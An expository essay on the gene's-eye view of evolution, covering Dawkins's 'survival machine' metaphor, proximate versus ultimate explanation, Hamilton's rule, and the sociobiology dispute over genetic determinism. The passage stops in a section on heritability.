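# The gene's-eye view of evolution and the dispute over whether organisms are vehicles for their genes

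## The question and the concepts it needs

To take the gene's-eye view of evolution is to explain it by asking which genes leave more copies than their rivals, and why. In the view's most famous statement, the zoologist Richard Dawkins wrote in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) that we are "survival machines", or "robot vehicles" that are "blindly programmed" to keep our selfish genes in existence. Fifty years on, people still argue about the book. In *Cinquant'anni di egoismo* (2026), the journalist Rowan Hooper finds its central thesis sound. The historian Nathaniel Comfort has called it outdated in *Nature*, which baffled the biologist Jerry Coyne, who replied in *Nathaniel Comfort's misguided take on The Selfish Gene at 50* (2026).

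Some of the dispute arises because readers can take the statement "organisms are vehicles for their genes" as a claim about what evolution preserves, what organisms are for, or what organisms want.

The claim about preservation is the most modest. A body dies, and in sexual species nothing copies it whole. Copies of a gene can pass from one body to the next, so the gene can outlast very many of the bodies that carry it. On this reading, "survival machine" just means that genes reside in bodies between one generation and the next. Someone could accept this without having a view about what bodies are for.

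The first chapter of Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* lists "What are we for?" among the deep problems that Darwin's theory lets us face without superstition, and the second ends by saying of the genes that "their preservation is the ultimate rationale for our existence". That is a claim about function, and it needs its own argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005) separates two easily confused questions: who benefits from selection in the long run, and who ends up with the adaptations, meaning the useful features that selection has built up. A biologist can hold that the surviving genes are the long-run beneficiaries and also that adaptations, such as a deer's fast legs, belong to the organism.

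Dawkins's definitions of selfishness and altruism were "behavioural, not subjective", so they don't depend on what an organism wants. An act is altruistic if it lowers the actor's chances of survival and raises someone else's. A worker bee that dies from stinging a honey thief is an altruist by this test, whatever does or doesn't go on inside the bee. But "programmed" suggests that the organism has a goal inside it, and "we are born selfish", which Dawkins wrote in the same chapter as the definitions, sounds like a remark about character. A reader who takes him this way will suspect that a mother's care for her child hides an interest in getting her genes copied, a reading Dawkins rejected.

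Dawkins's account of how genes control behaviour makes the word "programmed" more precise. Genes act by controlling the manufacture of proteins, and building an embryo that way can take months, but an animal has only a fraction of a second to react when an owl flies overhead. Dawkins therefore compares genes to the programmer of a chess program, who writes in the rules and some advice, such as not to leave the king unguarded, but takes no part in the game. In *A Survival Machine* (1996), he likewise says that the machines are programmed in advance because nobody can send them orders from day to day.

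The program might contain the goal of preserving genes, or it might contain many rules and urges that happened to preserve genes in the past. Dawkins imagined a species whose genes gave the brain a single instruction, to do whatever it thought best to keep them alive. He added that no species had got that far.

### Genes, alleles and fitness

DNA is a long chain molecule made of four kinds of small unit, and cells use the order of those units as a guide for making proteins. The DNA sits in packages called chromosomes. Most human cells have 46, in 23 pairs, with one member of each pair from each parent. In one common usage, a gene is a stretch of chromosome that codes for a single protein chain, and its locus is its place on the chromosome. A gene's alleles are the alternative versions that can occupy that locus. Since chromosomes come in pairs, one person has at most two alleles at a given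 locus, though the population may contain many more. On the gene's-eye view, alleles are what compete, and Dawkins treats "allele" as a synonym for "rival".

His own use of "gene" is looser than the protein-coding one. He took it from the evolutionary biologist George C. Williams, who counted as a gene any piece of chromosome that can last, as copies, for enough generations for selection to work on it. The definition depends on how long a piece lasts because paired chromosomes swap segments when an animal makes sperm or eggs. This swapping soon breaks up long stretches, while short ones usually come through whole. A gene in this sense could be a fragment of a protein-coding stretch, or several neighbouring stretches that are rarely separated.

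An organism's phenotype is the set of its observable traits, including behaviour. Genes affect the phenotype through development. Dawkins gives the example of a predator's claws. A change in a gene alters how the embryo grows, the claws come out sharper, the animal catches more prey, and the altered gene is passed to more offspring.

Biologists use the phrase "a gene for" some behaviour to compare alleles, but it regularly misleads people into thinking that one gene produces the behaviour alone. Dawkins defines a gene for altruism as any gene that affects the growth of the nervous system in a way that makes altruistic behaviour more likely. He illustrates the inheritance of behaviour with honey bees. Workers in some strains find grubs with a disease called foul brood, uncap their wax cells and throw the grubs out of the hive. W. C. Rothenbuhler crossed a hygienic strain with one that did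 none of this, and none of the first-generation hybrid hives cleaned out their grubs. The hybrids still had the alleles for hygiene, but these were recessive. A recessive allele has no visible effect when its partner at the locus is the rival version, so it can pass through bodies that show no sign of it.

Natural selection occurs when individuals differ in some trait, the difference affects how many offspring they leave, and the offspring tend to inherit the trait. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a herd of deer in which some run faster than others. The faster deer escape predators more often, so they leave more offspring. These offspring also tend to be fast, so the herd's average speed increases over the generations.

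Fitness is the number of offspring an individual of a certain type can be expected to leave in a certain environment. It does not necessarily reflect health or merit. A deer in superb condition that cannot breed has a fitness of zero. Because fitness depends on expected rather than actual offspring, a fast deer killed by lightning before its first mating season still had high fitness.

A little arithmetic shows how selection works on alleles. Take the simplest case, in which every offspring inherits its parent's version of a gene and chance plays no part. Let p be the share of the herd with the allele for speed, w the average number of offspring its carriers leave, and v the average for everyone else. In the next generation the share will be

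p′ = pw / (pw + (1 − p)v)

If carriers leave 5 per cent more offspring than the others, and the allele starts in one deer out of a hundred, half the herd will have it after about 94 generations and 99 per cent after about 188, so a small advantage is enough given time. The formula has no term for what any deer is trying to do. The numbers w and v measure only how many offspring there were, and deer with different motives could produce the same numbers.

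### Why a bird feeds its chicks

Parents that sacrifice a great deal to feed their young are among the most common animal altruists by Dawkins's definition. There are two kinds of answer to why a bird does this.

One question is what prompts a parent bird to bring food now. Hungry chicks beg, and begging gets a parent to bring food. In *Size matters but hunger prevails*, a study of blue tits, nestlings that had gone without food begged for an average of 4.52 seconds, against 2.37 seconds in the control condition. In *An Experimental Test of the Information Model for Negotiation of Biparental Care*, researchers played recordings of begging calls to parent birds, and the birds brought food more often than in a control period, whether their nestlings were young, middle-aged or older. The increase did not differ significantly between mothers and fathers, and how often a bird had been feeding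 its chicks beforehand had no detectable effect on it.

So the sound of begging alone can prompt a parent to bring food, even when the brood is no hungrier. The chick doesn't have to be related to the parent. *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood-Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* cites earlier work reporting that a single cuckoo chick's calls stimulate reed warbler foster parents as much as a whole brood of warblers would. The mechanism is somewhat imprecise, though. In the blue tit study, the hungry chicks' siblings, which had missed no meals, also begged longer than usual. And *Parental influence on begging call structure in zebra finches* notes that findings differ on how strongly parents respond to the intensity of begging.

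The other sort of answer explains how birds evolved to respond to begging. Over the history of a species, most of the chicks in a bird's nest were its own and carried copies of its alleles. Birds that ignored begging raised fewer of these chicks, so alleles that made parents responsive spread. The playback experiment provides no evidence for this explanation, which would need evidence that responsive parents raise more surviving young and that their young inherit the responsiveness.

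Biologists call the first sort of explanation proximate and the second ultimate. Ernst Mayr gave the classic statement of the distinction in *Cause and Effect in Biology* (1961), where he asked why a warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire had started south on the night of 25 August. The proximate causes were the shortening days, which had made the warbler ready to migrate, and a mass of cold air that arrived that day and set it off. The ultimate causes were that an insect-eater would starve in a New Hampshire winter, and that the warbler had inherited from its ancestors a genetic constitution that makes it respond to such cues. A screech owl nesting beside it lacked that constitution and did not migrate.

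The two kinds of explanation don't compete. Mayr thought that biologists had got into needless, heated arguments by failing to see this, and quoted an example. Earlier writers had explained the growth of a tadpole's legs as an adaptation to life on land. The physiologist Jacques Loeb objected that, as the researcher Gudernatsch had shown, feeding thyroid gland to a tadpole makes it grow legs when it is far too young to leave the water. Both can be right, since Loeb was explaining what triggers the legs and the earlier writers why frogs have them.

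Two ultimate explanations can compete, though. The zebra finch paper gives two for begging. In the first, chicks evolved to manipulate their parents into giving more than is best for the parents. In the second, begging has enough drawbacks for chicks to be an honest sign of need, and parents evolved to use it. Either history could explain why a parent goes to find food when it hears a chick call.

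The word "ultimate" is unfortunate, because it suggests the real reason behind the apparent one. "The bird feeds its chicks in order to spread its genes" could be a short account of how the feeding response evolved or a claim about the bird's own aim. Mayr wrote that an individual with a program can act purposefully, as when a bird sets off on migration or an animal avoids a predator, but that a historical process such as natural selection can't. So if the feeding has a purpose, it is the bird's, and we still have to find out what it is.

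Laland, Sterelny and colleagues (2011) criticise Mayr's distinction in *Cause and Effect in Biology Revisited*. They agree that how-questions and why-questions differ, but they think the migration example makes the difference look clearer than it usually is. Warblers' behaviour doesn't change the seasons, whereas a peacock's tail evolved because peahens preferred it, and that preference was evolving too. The peahen's choice is a proximate mechanism in her and part of the ultimate explanation of his tail. Begging is probably similar, since parents' responses affect which calls benefit chicks, and the calls affect which responses benefit parents. In such cases the how-question and the why-question are still different, but answering either one requires facts about the other.

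### From the process to the product

Dawkins thought we could infer the traits of whatever survives selection from the conditions it survived. If a man has lived long and done well among Chicago gangsters, he wrote, we can guess that he is tough and quick on the trigger. Genes have lasted for millions of years in a competitive world, so we should expect them to be "selfish", in his behavioural sense. He allowed that such guesses can be wrong. He also allowed that, although selfish genes usually make for selfish individuals, under special conditions a gene does best by making its carrier altruistic.

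It is hard to say how far this kind of reasoning can go. Mayr describes a cowbird that grows up in the nest of another species and, as soon as it is independent, seeks out other young cowbirds, though it has never seen one. He also describes a newly hatched goose, which accepts as its parent the first moving object it can follow. One could give roughly the same explanation for both, that selection favours birds that can recognise their own kind. But someone who knew only that explanation couldn't predict that a gosling will follow the wrong moving object if it meets that first, while a cowbird raised by warblers will still look for cowbirds.

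A defender of the reasoning can fairly reply that the rough story omits how long cowbirds have been growing up in other birds' nests. Cowbirds that learned their species from their foster parents would have courted warblers, and selection would have removed them. Given this fuller history, the difference is about what one would expect. But the fuller history still covers only reproductive results. It may support a prediction about which birds a cowbird will join, while leaving it unclear whether the cowbird wants company, a mate, or only the sight of a certain kind of feather.

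We may therefore need separate answers for behaviour and aims, and for familiar and unfamiliar surroundings. In each case, the question is whether we can work out from a true account of a selection process alone what its products will do or what they are after, or whether we also have to look inside them.

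## How the gene came to be seen as the beneficiary of evolution, 1930–1976

Dawkins did not think he was the first to treat the gene as the unit of selection. Ågren (2023), in *Genes and organisms in the legacy of the modern synthesis*, quotes him recalling that the idea seemed implicit in the orthodox theory of evolution. Much of it was, and the mathematics goes back to *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* (1930), by the English statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher. But Fisher's mathematics only describes which alleles become more common. The further idea that adaptations exist for the good of genes came in the 1960s, largely from an argument about why animals help each other.

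### Selection as a change in gene frequencies

Darwin had no working theory of inheritance, and he probably believed that parents' traits blend in their children. Blending would remove most of the variation that natural selection needs. If each child were the exact average of its parents, and parents paired up at random, the variance in height (the average squared distance from the mean) would halve every generation, and less than a thousandth of it would remain after ten. Gregor Mendel's breeding experiments showed that parents instead pass on discrete units, whose effects can disappear in hybrids and reappear unchanged in later generations.

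Height and many other traits vary smoothly, which was hard to explain if genes are discrete units. Fisher's solution was that many alleles with small effects can add up to what looks like smooth variation, as Ågren told the physicist Sean Carroll in *Arvid Ågren on the Gene's-Eye View of Evolution*. If ten loci affect height, and each copy of a "tall" allele adds one centimetre, a person with two alleles at each locus can have from 0 to 20 tall ones. That gives 21 possible heights, with most people near the middle, and differences in diet make the steps between them less distinct. Selection for height then slightly changes the allele frequencies at all ten loci.

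Each copy of an allele sits in a different body, so Fisher worked out whether an allele would spread by averaging its effect on reproduction across all the bodies that carry it. If an allele for thicker fur raises the number of offspring by 10 per cent in three-fifths of those bodies, and lowers it by 5 per cent in the rest, where other genes already keep the animal warm, it adds 4 per cent on average and spreads. But the average depends on which other genes are common. As Ågren points out, this makes the rest of the genome part of an allele's environment, just as rainfall and temperature are.

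The American geneticist Sewall Wright, another founder of the mathematical theory, disliked this. He wrote in 1931 that selection relates to the whole organism and its environment, "not to genes as such", and he was still objecting in 1980. Ågren therefore traces the gene's-eye view to Fisher's version of the theory in particular, which makes Dawkins's appeal to orthodoxy a bit too strong. Even in Fisher's version, a rise in an allele's frequency is a fact about a population and does not establish whether anything happened for the allele's sake.

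### For the good of the species

Many biologists of the time explained behaviour without considering allele frequencies. If an animal helped others at great harm to itself, they said that it acted for the good of the group or the species. The zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards went furthest, arguing in 1962 that animals limit their breeding so that their population won't exhaust its food. He argued that groups that bred without restraint would starve and that restrained groups would replace them.

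Group selection is vulnerable to cheating. A reviewer in The Freethinker illustrates this with meerkats, which take turns watching for predators while the others forage. Imagine a mutant that never stands guard. It still hears the alarm when a hawk comes over, but it never takes the sentry's risks, so it leaves more offspring than its companions. Shirkers then become more common within the group, even though the group gets worse at spotting hawks. Selection between groups could reverse this only if groups full of shirkers died out fast enough and shirkers didn't keep moving into the honest groups. That is possible but unlikely, because individuals die and breed much faster than groups do.

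George Williams made the case against such explanations in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966). Ågren reports that they exasperated him so much that he told his wife Doris, also a biologist, that he would rather quit biology than stay in a field that thought them sound. Williams wanted biologists to use the word "adaptation" strictly, and called it an "onerous" concept. A flying fish must get back into the water or it will die, but gravity brings it down, so nobody needs to suppose that it has an adaptation for falling. Where there is an adaptation, Williams wanted biologists to assume selection at the simplest level that fits the evidence. For instance, if each deer in a herd runs fast to save itself, the speed of the herd is only a by-product and doesn't need to be explained by selection among herds.

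This argument favors looking at individuals rather than groups. Williams went further, from individuals to genes, using Socrates as his example. Hemlock destroyed Socrates' body, and something else soon would have if it hadn't. His genotype, meaning his particular combination of genes, was lost with it. Any children he had each received half of his genes, mixed with their mother's. "Socrates' genes may be with us yet, but not his genotype", Williams wrote. Selection among Greeks in the fourth century BC could have a cumulative effect only through something that outlasted their bodies.

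The molecules in Socrates' cells are gone too. Their sequence may survive, copied from one molecule to the next, and both Williams and Dawkins came to think of genes as information. Mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy, have a little DNA of their own. Sexual shuffling doesn't break it up, so by their definition all of it counts as one gene, an odd consequence that Ågren accepts.

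### Hamilton's rule

Once biologists stopped explaining traits by the good of the species, they needed another explanation for sterile worker bees. Fisher had found part of one in 1930, when he asked how caterpillars could evolve a nasty taste if a bird has to bite one to discover it. The bitten caterpillar may die, but the bird then avoids others like it. Those feeding nearby are often the bitten caterpillar's siblings, which tend to have the same alleles.

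The British biologist W. D. Hamilton turned this kind of reasoning into a general theory in papers of 1963 and 1964. An allele that makes its carriers help a relative will spread if

rb > c

Here the cost, c, is the number of offspring that the helper gives up, and the benefit, b, is the number of extra offspring that the relative has because of the help. In simple cases, relatedness, r, is the probability that a given allele in the helper is also in the relative because both inherited it from the same ancestor.

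The rule follows from counting copies of the helping allele. Suppose the allele is rare, so that a carrier normally has one copy of it and one copy of its rival. Each sperm or egg gets one of the two at random, so each offspring has a one-half chance of inheriting the helping allele. A helper that gives up c offspring therefore loses c/2 copies on average. The relative has the allele with probability r, and if it does, each of its b extra offspring has the same one-half chance of inheriting it. The help therefore adds rb/2 copies on average. The allele gains more copies than it loses if rb/2 > c/2, or rb > c.

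For full siblings r is 1/2, because whichever parent gave the helper the allele had an even chance of giving it to the sibling too. Suppose a bird gives up two chicks of its own to help its sister raise five more than she would have alone. Then rb is 2.5 and c is 2, so the allele spreads. The two lost chicks would have carried one copy on average, and the sister's five extra chicks carry 1.25. Three extra chicks would carry only 0.75 copies, and the allele would decline. It neither spreads nor declines if the sister raises four extra chicks, or if a first cousin, for whom r is 1/8, raises sixteen.

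The biologist J. B. S. Haldane allegedly said that he would lay down his life for two brothers or eight cousins, a remark that The Freethinker repeats. Under Hamilton's rule, either sacrifice would, on average, save only as many copies of his genes as it destroyed, so selection would favour it only if it saved at least three brothers or nine cousins.

The definition of r can be confusing, because any two members of a species have most of their DNA in common. Selection still does not favor helping everyone, since an allele spreads only by increasing its share of the population. Suppose organisms have just one copy of each gene, and let p be the allele's share. A carrier's relative has the allele, either through their common ancestor or by chance, with probability r + (1 − r)p. This is r(1 − p) above the population's share, while the carrier, which certainly has the allele, is 1 − p above it.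 An extra offspring for the relative therefore raises the allele's share r times as much as an extra offspring for the carrier would, whether the allele is rare or common. For a random stranger r is zero, so helping it adds offspring that are no more likely than average to have the allele, and the helper has fewer offspring of its own.

No animal has to do this calculation. The rule concerns averages over many nests, so it can hold for the habit of feeding begging chicks even though a reed warbler that feeds a cuckoo reduces its own chances of reproducing without helping its kin.

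Hamilton described his discovery in two ways. In 1963 he wrote that an allele for altruism spreads or not depending on whether the behaviour is "of benefit to the gene". In 1964 he kept the individual at the centre and introduced inclusive fitness, which counts an individual's effects on its own reproduction and on that of its relatives, with the effects on relatives weighted by r. Selection should then make organisms look as if they were designed to maximise this quantity. The two descriptions usually give the same answers, but Dawkins and the biologist John Maynard Smith much preferred the first. Maynard Smith called inclusive fitness an "absolute swine to calculate", and Dawkins called it a last-ditch attempt to rescue the individual. Ågren, who sides with them, concedes that most of his colleagues have kept to Hamilton's organism-centred description.

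### The argument from the permanence of genes

*The Selfish Gene* joined these pieces into one argument. Dawkins starts from the fact that living things look designed, which the clergyman William Paley had used in 1802 as evidence for a creator. If natural selection did the designing, it makes sense to ask for whose benefit. Selection builds a complicated thing such as an eye through small improvements over a great many generations, so whatever benefits in the long run has to last that long. Bodies die too soon. Groups last longer, but they split, merge and exchange members, and so lose whatever made them distinct. Genes last in the form of copies. They can also multiply, and cells copy them very accurately. In a later restatement, Edge's *A Survival Machine*, Dawkins added that every one of our genes, new mutations aside, has come down through an unbroken line of bodies that reproduced,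 so the genes we find today are the ones that were good at building such bodies. Dawkins concludes that adaptations are for the good of the genes.

The last step is the weakest, because lasting a long time isn't enough to make something the beneficiary of an adaptation. Humans still carry a recognisable gene for making vitamin C, as Ågren mentioned to Carroll, but it stopped working long ago in our ancestors. It has come down through the same unbroken line of successful bodies as its neighbours, yet nothing in us is for its benefit. Dawkins needs genes that last because of what they do. He has a good case for those genes, since an adaptation is there because it got certain alleles copied. Whether this makes the adaptation "for the good of" the alleles is partly a question of wording, because an allele can do well only by being copied. A deer's fast legs got alleles copied by saving deer,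 so one could just as truthfully say that the legs are good for deer.

A gene can't build a leg alone, so Dawkins also had to explain how competing genes could produce a well-coordinated body. He compares genes to oarsmen, bodies to boats, loci to seats, and rival alleles to candidates for the same seat. The analogy, which restates Fisher's averaging, has a coach who wants the best possible crew. Every day he shuffles the candidates into new crews and races the boats against each other. A strong rower will sometimes lose because he shares a boat with a weak one, but over many races the strong rowers turn up in winning boats more often than chance would predict, and the coach keeps them.

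The best rower for a seat also depends on who else is available. Dawkins imagines that crew members have to talk to each other, and that some rowers speak only English and others only German. If most of the candidates speak English, a German speaker will usually be in a boat where nobody understands him, and he'll tend to lose however well he rows. The coach could therefore end up with a harmonious crew without judging crews for harmony. In the same way, alleles for a meat-eater's teeth do better in a population where alleles for a meat-eater's gut are already common. The analogy is limited because the coach, unlike natural selection, has a purpose in running the trials.

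"Selfish" is a strange word for genes that succeed by working well with others. Dawkins defined selfishness in animals by the effects of their behaviour, but genes don't behave in the ordinary sense. Brown (2026), in *Not selfish — and not really genes*, finds two meanings of the word in Dawkins's book. In the first, a gene is selfish if it spreads at the expense of some of its carriers, as when a worker bee dies stinging an intruder and the queen lives to lay more eggs with the same gene. In the second, a gene is selfish if it is distinct enough for selection to act on it. Brown thinks a new word for the second meaning would have prevented a lot of confusion. It might also have prevented some of the quarrel with the philosopher Mary Midgley, who soon attacked the book for its talk of selfishness.

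### A program that plays without its programmer

Dawkins conceded a good deal of control to the brain when he compared genes to the programmer of a chess computer, because a programmer who can't intervene has to leave the choice of each move to the program. He called the genes policy-makers and the brain the executive. He made the same point with *A for Andromeda*, a science-fiction story in which beings near a distant star want to influence events on Earth. They are too far away to hold a conversation, so they transmit instructions for building a computer that acts for them. Dawkins likened the brain to the computer and the genes, which work too slowly to steer behaviour directly, to the distant beings.

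In his essay on the anniversary of *The Selfish Gene*, Comfort charged that the gene's-eye view makes organisms passive. Coyne replied that organisms *are* passive, since the behaviour through which they affect the spread of genes is itself a product of genes. But Coyne's reply concerns where the capacity for behaviour came from. Dawkins compares genes to the programmer of a chess program, who gives the program its whole capacity to play but sits idle during the game while the program works out each move.

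A policy made in advance can also turn out badly. Dawkins describes a polar bear's white coat as a kind of prediction by its genes that the bear will be born among snow. In a hot desert the prediction would be wrong. Brains allow less specific policies. One is to learn by repeating whatever is followed by certain sensations, such as a sweet taste, and avoiding whatever is followed by others, such as nausea. This works if sweetness usually comes with food worth eating. Dawkins notes that this policy doesn't allow for saccharin, or for the dangers of sugar where sugar is plentiful. The animal pursues the sweet taste and need not aim to copy its genes, even though the copying of genes explains why it likes sweetness.

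At the end of the 1976 edition of *The Selfish Gene*, after discussing memes, his proposed units of culture, Dawkins wrote, "We, alone on earth, can rebel against the tyranny of the selfish replicators." He argued that people can do this because, unlike genes, they can imagine the results of their actions and give up a short-term advantage for a better outcome later. In notes to the 1989 edition, he added that we rebel in a small way whenever we use contraception.

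But "rebel" is misleading, because it suggests that genes keep giving orders, which strong-minded people can defy. On Dawkins's own account, the orders stopped once the brain was built, so someone who puts saccharin in coffee isn't defying anything. Nor does an organism need foresight to act against its genes' interests, in Dawkins's sense of "interests", since a reed warbler does so every time it feeds a cuckoo. Humans may be special in that we can understand the theory and still decide that we want something else. Dawkins was entitled to claim that much, and it follows from his chess comparison.

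### The argument at fifty

Dawkins still defends his argument and doesn't think genomics has dated it. In the epilogue to the 2026 anniversary edition, which The Freethinker quotes, he recalls that when the book first appeared nobody had coined the word "genomics", and the completed human genome was a quarter of a century away. In another passage, which Brown quotes, he writes that genomics is the study of what genes actually are, while genetics is about how inherited traits pass down the generations, and he treats genes as things one can count, whatever their chemistry.

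This defence works well for Hamilton's rule. The derivation needs only units that pass from parent to offspring with known odds, and population geneticists had built their models before anyone knew that genes were made of DNA. The defence works less well for the argument from permanence, which depends on how accurately cells copy genes and how finely recombination cuts up chromosomes. The claim that genes act too slowly to direct behaviour also depends on chemistry. On Earth these physical facts about genes happen to favour Dawkins, but both arguments still depend on them.

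Philosophers disagree about how well *The Selfish Gene* has aged. Samir Okasha, a philosopher of biology at the University of Bristol, lectured on the book in Norway in March 2026. According to the University of Bergen's announcement, *The Selfish Gene at 50* (2026), he argued that many of Dawkins's insights are "importantly correct" despite the criticisms and fifty years of new science. Tanghe (2025), in *The Selfish Gene at 50*, calls the book a millstone as well as a milestone, and says that Dawkins advanced its message for the wrong reason, as a misguided argument against group selection.

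There is a strong case for Tanghe's view on group selection. The argument from permanence counts against bodies even more than groups, because bodies don't last as long. If a temporary body can serve as a vehicle for genes, then in principle so can a temporary group, and an allele that spread by helping whole groups survive would be just as much a "selfish gene" as one that spread by sharpening claws. Selection between groups looks weak because shirkers, like the shirking meerkat, may spread faster than groups die out. Biologists have to settle this by measuring both rates in each species, since genes are equally permanent either way.

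## Sociobiology and the charge of genetic determinism, from 1975

When *The Selfish Gene* came out, biologists were already arguing over genes and human behaviour. The argument began with *Sociobiology: The New Synthesis* (1975), a survey of animal social behaviour by the Harvard entomologist Edward O. Wilson. Dawkins had nearly finished his own book before he saw Wilson's. Most of Wilson's 27 chapters deal with animals, but in the last he proposed to look at humans as a zoologist from another planet would, using the methods that had worked on other species.

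In November 1975, sixteen scientists, teachers, doctors and students from the Boston area attacked Wilson's *Sociobiology* in an open letter, *Against “Sociobiology”* (Allen, Beckwith and colleagues, 1975). The signers belonged to what became the Sociobiology Study Group and included Wilson's Harvard colleagues Richard Lewontin and Stephen Jay Gould. They placed Wilson in a long line of "biological determinists" and wrote that earlier theories of this kind had provided a basis for American sterilisation laws and for the eugenics policies that led to the Nazi gas chambers. Wilson replied in The New York Review of Books that this was an "ugly, irresponsible, and totally false accusation". Two of the signers worked in his building, but he had learned of the letter only three days before it appeared.

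The letter charges that Wilson thought genes fix human behaviour, that his theory justifies the existing social order, and that he had little evidence for the theory. Someone could accept any one of these charges and reject the others.

### Determinism and the social order

The two sides were closer on determinism than they sounded. The signers said they were "not denying that there are genetic components to human behavior", but suspected that human universals lie more in eating, excreting and sleeping than in warfare or the use of money. Wilson (1976), in *Academic Vigilantism and the Political Significance of Sociobiology*, put the truth about social behaviour between the genetic and environmental extremes, nearer the environmental one. He denied that there was one gene for spite and another for homosexuality, since such tendencies must depend on large numbers of genes. He based his idea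 of genetic control on comparisons between species. It seemed inconceivable to him that anyone could raise human beings to live like ring-tailed lemurs.

Each side also made the other look more extreme than it was. Wilson told his readers that the signers thought social behaviour "entirely learned", a stronger claim than any in their letter. The signers quoted the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky on how culture had taken over from genes in human evolution, then presented "the very opposite could be true" as Wilson's reply. In Wilson's book that sentence comes fourteen lines later, in a separate argument that a trait's absence from a few societies doesn't prove it has no genetic basis.

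The political charge is harder to dismiss. The signers summed up Wilson's reasoning as "what exists is adaptive, what is adaptive is good, therefore what exists is good". Wilson had rejected this reasoning a month before the letter, in The New York Times Magazine, where he warned against the naturalistic fallacy of inferring what should be from what is. He wrote that a tendency to make war on competing groups might be in our genes because it helped our Neolithic ancestors, but could now lead to global suicide.

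But in October 1975 Wilson had also guessed, in a passage that The Harvard Crimson's *Sociobiology* quotes, that a genetic bias would keep a substantial division of labour between the sexes "even in the most free and egalitarian of future societies". He thought that even with identical education and equal access to every profession, men would probably still play a disproportionate part in politics, business and science. This is a claim about how far reform can go, not about whether the arrangement is good, so it doesn't commit the naturalistic fallacy. But if people believe it and it is false, they will put up with discrimination they could have ended, even if nobody argues that discrimination is right. Wilson's views on ethics therefore can't settle the political charge. It depends a lot on whether he had good evidence, and he offered this particular claim as "my own guess".

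### The charge of weak evidence

The signers had several complaints about evidence. They pointed out that societies can change completely in a few generations, and Wilson agreed that gene frequencies don't change that fast. He appealed to a "multiplier effect", by which a small genetic change could produce a large social one, but the signers said he gave no basis for it. They also objected that he used words such as "slavery" and "caste" for ants, which made the human institutions look natural. Wilson had a good answer to this, because he had written that ant slavery probably holds no lesson for our species, the analogy being much too remote.

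He answered the general complaint by saying that the last chapter offered hypotheses and was meant as a beginning. That is reasonable for a scientist, but it does not explain how anyone would get from the hypotheses to conclusions about people.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher examined that route in *Vaulting Ambition* (1985), the most careful version of this charge. Kitcher had no quarrel with much of the work on animals. His target was what he called "pop sociobiology", the ambitious claims about human nature, and he reconstructed the argument for them as a ladder with four rungs:

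1. A model shows that a certain behaviour would have maximised people's fitness in their usual environment.
2. Nearly everyone behaves that way, so natural selection produced the behaviour.
3. Selection can only work on genetic differences, so people today differ genetically from ancestors who lacked the behaviour.
4. The behaviour will therefore be hard to change by changing society.

The argument can fail at any rung. At the second, for example, people everywhere carry water in hollow things, and this surely helps them survive, but they could all have worked it out or learned it from their parents. The fourth rung is the one that matters politically, and it doesn't follow even if the other three hold, because a genetic difference that led to some behaviour in the old environment may lead to a different behaviour in a new one. Kitcher also argued that the standard of evidence should rise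 with the harm that a mistake would do. A biologist who is wrong about how dung flies mate can publish a correction, but a mistake about what women are capable of may affect schooling and hiring before anyone corrects it.

### "Created" or "control"

Lewontin, the neurobiologist Steven Rose and the psychologist Leon Kamin published a book-length attack, *Not in Our Genes*, in 1984, and this time they also criticised Dawkins. The Harvard Crimson's *Redetermining Genetic Determinism* welcomed the book as a rebuttal of the "widely publicized news" that genes control all social behaviour. Neither Wilson nor Dawkins had made that claim, and a dispute followed over exactly what Dawkins had said.

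Dawkins wrote of the genes that "they created us, body and mind". *Not in Our Genes* changes "created" to "control", as the psychologist Steven Pinker complained in *The Blank Slate* (2002). Pinker also said that Lewontin had used the altered version repeatedly. Lewontin quoted the line correctly in a 1998 review for The New York Review of Books, but introduced it by describing us as robots "under the direction of the genes".

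The change matters because one can create a thing without controlling what it does afterwards. But Dawkins also used the word "control". In the chapter with the chess program, he wrote that genes control what an animal does, though not "with their fingers on puppet strings", and he compared their control to a programmer's. The critics' version is therefore close to something he believed, but it omits this qualification, and without it the claim is genetic determinism.

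### What a "gene for" something is

Dawkins had already set out his main answer to the charge in *In Defence of Selfish Genes* (1981), a reply to Mary Midgley, who among other things accused him of fatalism. He explained that neither a gene for altruism nor a gene for brown eyes works alone. A gene for brown eyes accounts for a difference between people. Given a normal environment and the usual other genes, people who have it have brown eyes, and people who have a rival allele instead have eyes of another colour. If everybody had two copies of the brown-eye allele and all eyes were brown, the phrase "gene for brown eyes" would strictly have no meaning.

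It follows that there can be a gene for something as complicated as reading, which was Dawkins's example. If a certain allele always caused a brain lesion that stopped its carriers from learning to read, geneticists would by convention call the ordinary allele at that locus a gene for reading, even though it contains no instructions for reading. In a tribe where almost everyone had the damaging allele, only the few people with the ordinary one would be literate, and if everyone had the chance to go to school, literacy would run in families according to Mendel's laws. Dawkins stressed that he knew of no evidence for a real gene of this kind.

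Dawkins compared the genome to a recipe. No crumb of a cake corresponds to a particular word in its recipe, because the whole recipe makes the whole cake. But if a cook changes one word, such as "plain" flour to "self-raising", bakes a hundred cakes from each version, and finds a consistent difference between the two batches, that word accounts for the difference.

Dawkins's definition of a gene "for" a trait is a good reply to the charge of determinism, because it includes the environment. Without schools, his gene for reading would not be a gene for reading. He suggested that in the Pleistocene, the age of hunting and gathering, the damaging allele might have counted as a gene "for being unable to read animal footprints". Someone who knew everything about how selection acted on the ordinary allele then would know that it helped people to track animals, but would have no reason to predict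 that there would be novels.

The reply, though, makes "there is a gene for X" a rather weak claim. It doesn't specify how the gene works, or whether the gene has much to do with X in particular. Dawkins noted that a gene for total blindness also prevents reading. Something other than a gene can also make the difference. In a population where everyone has the ordinary allele, schooling may explain why some people can read and others can't. Later writers developed this symmetry between genes and other causes of development into the "parity thesis".

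The reply also doesn't supply the evidence that Wilson's critics were asking for. Dawkins correctly pointed out that anyone who calls a trait a Darwinian adaptation must believe that there was once at least one gene for it, since selection can't change a species unless the differences it acts on are genetic. But the critics doubted that traits such as conformity were adaptations, so they could accept his inference and still doubt that there were genes for those traits.

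### Heritability and phenylketonuria

Figures such as "60 per cent genetic" are usually heritabilities, which estimate how much of the variation in a trait within a population is due to genetic differences. They don't measure how much upbringing can change the trait. Yet many people who would never say that genes fix behaviour take "60 per cent genetic" to mean that upbringing can change only the other 40 per cent. *Genes, environments & behaviors* quotes two molecular evolutionists who wrote that "genes control 62% of our cognitive ability".

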